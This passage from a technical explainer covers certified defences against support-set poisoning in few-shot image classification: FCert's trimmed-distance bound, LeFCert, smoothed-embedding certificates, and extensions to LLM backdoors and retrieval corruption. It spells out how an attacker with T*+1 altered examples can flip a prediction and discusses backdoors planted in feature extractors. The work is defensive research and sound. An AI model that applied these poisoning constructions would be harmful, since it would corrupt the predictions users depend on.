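The second row has no guarantee because T is larger than K′, so a false distance can remain after trimming, and the attacker can make it arbitrarily large. A larger K′ therefore tolerates more poisoned examples. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a larger K′ reduced accuracy on clean support sets only slightly, and they use the largest possible K′ by default.

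They also prove that T* is tight, meaning that without further assumptions some attack with T* + 1 altered examples will change the prediction or produce a tie. Their proof constructs this attack from copies of genuine examples. Suppose the rival's distances are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and K′ = 2. One alteration per class gives bounds of 4 and 5, so the prediction stands. With two per class, the attacker can replace the predicted class's examples at distances 3 and 4 with copies of the one at 5, which raises the median to 5. Replacing the rival's examples at 5 and 6 with copies of the one at 4 lowers its median to 4, so the rival wins. Every image in this attack is genuine and correctly labelled. The user might notice the duplicates, but different photographs at similar distances would also work.

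The theorem assumes a clean support set, but a real user's set may already be poisoned. The guarantee is still useful because restoring the clean set would change only as many examples as the attacker did. If the user computes T* = 2 from this set and the attacker altered at most two examples, the clean set would have produced the same label. That label may still be wrong, and the guarantee does not apply if the attacker altered more than T* examples.

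### A limit per class or a limit in total

Wang and colleagues compute T* both for an attacker who may alter T examples in every class and for one who may alter T examples in total. In the second example above, T* is 1 under the per-class limit but 2 under the total limit. An attacker with two alterations in total can use both on the predicted class (5 against 6), one on each class (4 against 5) or both on the rival (3 against 4), and the prediction stays the same in all three cases. T* can't exceed K′ under either limit, because even an attacker under the total limit can make every alteration in one class.

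When 25 images are picked at random from a collection that is 1% poisoned, as in the earlier example, the chance of getting three or more poisoned ones is about 0.2%, so a total T* of 2 covers nearly every case. But it does not protect a user who takes all five images of a class from an album published by an attacker.

With one or two shots, FCert can't guarantee anything, because K′, which is (K − 1)/2 rounded down, is zero. K′ is 1 with three or four shots, 2 with five, 4 with ten and 7 with fifteen. In a one-shot task, an attacker who alters a class's only example controls everything the system learns about that class. If a class has two examples and they disagree, nothing in the class indicates which is false. Methods that take a majority vote have the same problem, since one genuine vote can't outnumber one false one.

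### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test queries that a system classifies correctly and whose T* is at least T. It is a lower limit on accuracy under any attack within the budget. Wang and colleagues compared FCert with three older certified methods, which they adapted to few-shot learning:

- **Partition aggregation** divides the support set into separate groups, builds a classifier from each and takes a majority vote. An altered example can affect only its own group's vote.
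- **Bagging** also takes a vote, but among 1,000 classifiers that each learn from a small random sample of the support set.
- **Nearest neighbours** takes a vote among the k support examples closest to the query.

These were the tests with CLIP and DINOv2 described earlier, on bird photographs, CIFAR-FS and tieredImageNet, a larger relative of miniImageNet. FCert was about as accurate as Prototypical Networks and linear probing on clean support sets, and had higher certified accuracy than the three older methods. Prototypical Networks and linear probing have no certificate, so Wang and colleagues measured their accuracy under the feature collision attack and found it was lower than FCert's certified accuracy. This is strong evidence for FCert, because a better attack could lower those two methods' accuracy further but could not lower FCert's below its certified level.

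In a separate test on bird images, FCert itself was attacked in 15-way 15-shot tasks with K′ = 5. Its accuracy was 98.0% without an attack, 97.4% with two altered images per class and 94.0% with four. With six, one more than K′, accuracy fell to 53.6%, and with eight it was zero.

Lai and colleagues later reran FCert and two of the older methods with CLIP on 5-way 10-shot tasks, using a limit on the total number of altered images. The certified accuracies, in percent, were as follows. LeFCert is their own method, which also uses the names of the classes:

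| Images | Method | T = 0 | T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | Nearest neighbours | 80 | 76 | 48 | 0 |
| CIFAR-FS | Partition aggregation | 88 | 86 | 60 | 0 |
| CIFAR-FS | FCert | 88 | 84 | 72 | 0 |
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert | 98 | 98 | 96 | 0 |
| tieredImageNet | Nearest neighbours | 82 | 76 | 56 | 0 |
| tieredImageNet | Partition aggregation | 88 | 82 | 66 | 0 |
| tieredImageNet | FCert | 92 | 88 | 70 | 0 |
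| tieredImageNet | LeFCert | 98 | 96 | 92 | 0 |
| Birds | Nearest neighbours | 86 | 78 | 46 | 0 |
| Birds | Partition aggregation | 94 | 92 | 66 | 0 |
| Birds | FCert | 96 | 88 | 66 | 0 |
| Birds | LeFCert | 96 | 94 | 84 | 0 |

FCert's lead over partition aggregation is less consistent here than in Wang and colleagues' results. With one altered image, partition aggregation beats FCert on CIFAR-FS and birds, and with three the two methods tie on birds. Each figure comes from only 50 queries, so a 2-point gap amounts to one image. FCert also did worse on CiteSeer, a network of scientific papers, where its clean accuracy was 53%, compared with 65% for partition aggregation.

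FCert's advantage over partition aggregation should be greater when the limit on altered images applies to each class. In a 5-way 5-shot task, one altered image per class makes five in total. If partition aggregation uses five groups, each altered image could fall in a different group, which would make all five votes suspect. FCert compares two classes at a time, so only two of the five altered images can affect any one comparison.

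FCert is also fast, since it only sorts and averages distances after it has the feature vectors. With CLIP, it took 7.6 milliseconds to prepare and 0.36 milliseconds to classify a query, about the same as a Prototypical Network. Preparation took 112 milliseconds for linear probing and 284 milliseconds for bagging.

Voting methods could offer stronger guarantees than the usual certificate, which assumes that one altered label is enough to change a group's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead compute how many labels an attacker must change in each group to change its vote. On CIFAR-10, an image classification benchmark, the median number of label changes tolerated was up to 26.5% higher with 10 groups analysed this way than with 1,000 groups under the usual assumption. Fewer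 groups would suit few-shot learning, where splitting 25 images five ways leaves one example of each class per group. But the certificate doesn't cover altered images, and the main results are for infinitely wide networks.

### Adding the names of the classes

LeFCert uses CLIP's vectors for the class names as anchors that a poisoner can't move. To FCert's trimmed distances it adds a second term:

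λ × (trimmed average distance from the class's images to its name) × (distance from the query to the name)

The constant λ sets the weight of the names. Lai and colleagues intend a name to count for more when the support images match it. But this formula multiplies by a distance rather than a similarity, so a name counts for more when the images don't match it.

Certified accuracy is impressive, at 84% to 96% on the three image collections when the attacker alters three of the 50 images. But CLIP can also classify images from the class names alone. A poisoned support set can't affect those predictions, so their certified accuracy equals their clean accuracy for every T, even in a one-shot task. Because Lai and colleagues did not include this method among their baselines, their results don't show how much guaranteed accuracy the support images add.

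All four methods score zero at T = 5, where the attacker can control half of a class. In theory, LeFCert can still certify some predictions at that point, because the distance it uses can't exceed 2, so a false distance can do only limited harm. In practice, this limit is too loose to help.

Lai and colleagues certify predictions beyond this point by also assuming a limit on how much an attacker can change each image. This version adds random noise to many copies of an image, removes it with an image generator and averages the feature vectors, so a small change to the image can move the average only slightly. On tieredImageNet it certified 62% of queries at T = 5 and 48% at T = 7. However, the permitted changes are tiny, as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes may not exceed 0.1. If pixels run from 0 to 1, an attacker could alter about 650 of an image's 150,528 colour values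 by one level out of 255. Changing every value by 8 levels, as Xu and colleagues allow on smaller images, would come to about 12 on the same measure. This version also took about an hour to run ten tasks, compared with 5.5 seconds for ordinary LeFCert.

A third version certifies many queries together. It tries every way of dividing the budget among the classes, counts how many queries each division puts at risk and reports the worst case. On CIFAR-FS with T = 4, this raised certified accuracy from 90% to 94%, compared with 37% for FCert. On tieredImageNet it rose from 71% to 85%, compared with 49% for FCert. These figures come from 500 queries on one task, so they don't show how much the results vary between tasks.

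### Trusted extractors and clean queries

FCert's guarantee assumes that the feature extractor is sound, so it doesn't cover a backdoor planted during meta-training. It also assumes that nobody has altered the query. A different certificate covers small changes to the query but assumes a clean support set. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, average a query's feature vector over many noisy copies, then compare the result with the class prototypes. If the noise has standard deviation σ, changing the query by r moves the average by at most Lr, where

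L = √(2/(πσ²))

The label therefore can't change while r is below γ/L, where γ is the distance from the averaged vector g to the boundary between the two nearest prototypes, c₁ and c₂:

γ = (‖c₂ − g‖² − ‖c₁ − g‖²) / (2‖c₂ − c₁‖)

The published formula and pseudocode mistakenly square the distance in the denominator. Any implementation that follows them will overstate the guarantee when the prototypes are less than 1 apart.

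Wang and colleagues suggest combining FCert with a certificate of this kind to resist backdoors, which involve both the support set and the query. If the query's feature vector can move by at most δ, every ordinary distance changes by at most δ, and so does R. The prediction would then stand if the gap between the two bounds is more than 2δ. In the first example, with K′ = 2 and one alteration per class, the bounds are 4 and 7, so the query's feature vector could move by less than 1.5 without changing the prediction. However, a certificate for small changes would probably not cover a change as large as the visible patch Liu and colleagues used.

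### Models that learn from their context

There seems to be no published certificate for tabular models or language models that learn a task from labelled examples in their input. FCert doesn't apply to them, because altering one example can change how these models represent all the others.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies a similar method to training data. It splits the data among several language models and combines their outputs, which cut the success rate of backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. The paper also distinguishes a guarantee that an output can't change from a guarantee that it can't change into something harmful. FCert's bounds could provide the second kind too. For example, a dermatologist could check that no permitted alteration to the support set would change a lesion's label from cancer to harmless, even if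 one might change it from one kind of cancer to another.

A closer parallel is *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), which protects language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. It splits the documents into groups, gets a separate answer from each group and combines the answers, so a few corrupted documents can affect only a few of the answers being combined.

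The same approach might work for a table. Suppose an operator divides 2,400 rows by position into 25 groups of 96 and has TabPFN make a prediction from each. An attacker who overwrites five rows with false copies of the target can change at most five votes, so a prediction that wins by 18 votes to 7 would still win by 13 to 12. But each prediction would use only 96 rows, which would probably make it less accurate, and the model would have to run 25 times.

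Alparslan proposes measures that require fewer resources but offer no guarantee: controlling who can write to the table, recording the context used for each prediction, and checking that context for duplicates of the target row. The duplicate check would catch the exact copies in Alparslan's experiments, but an attacker could try to evade it by changing the copies slightly.
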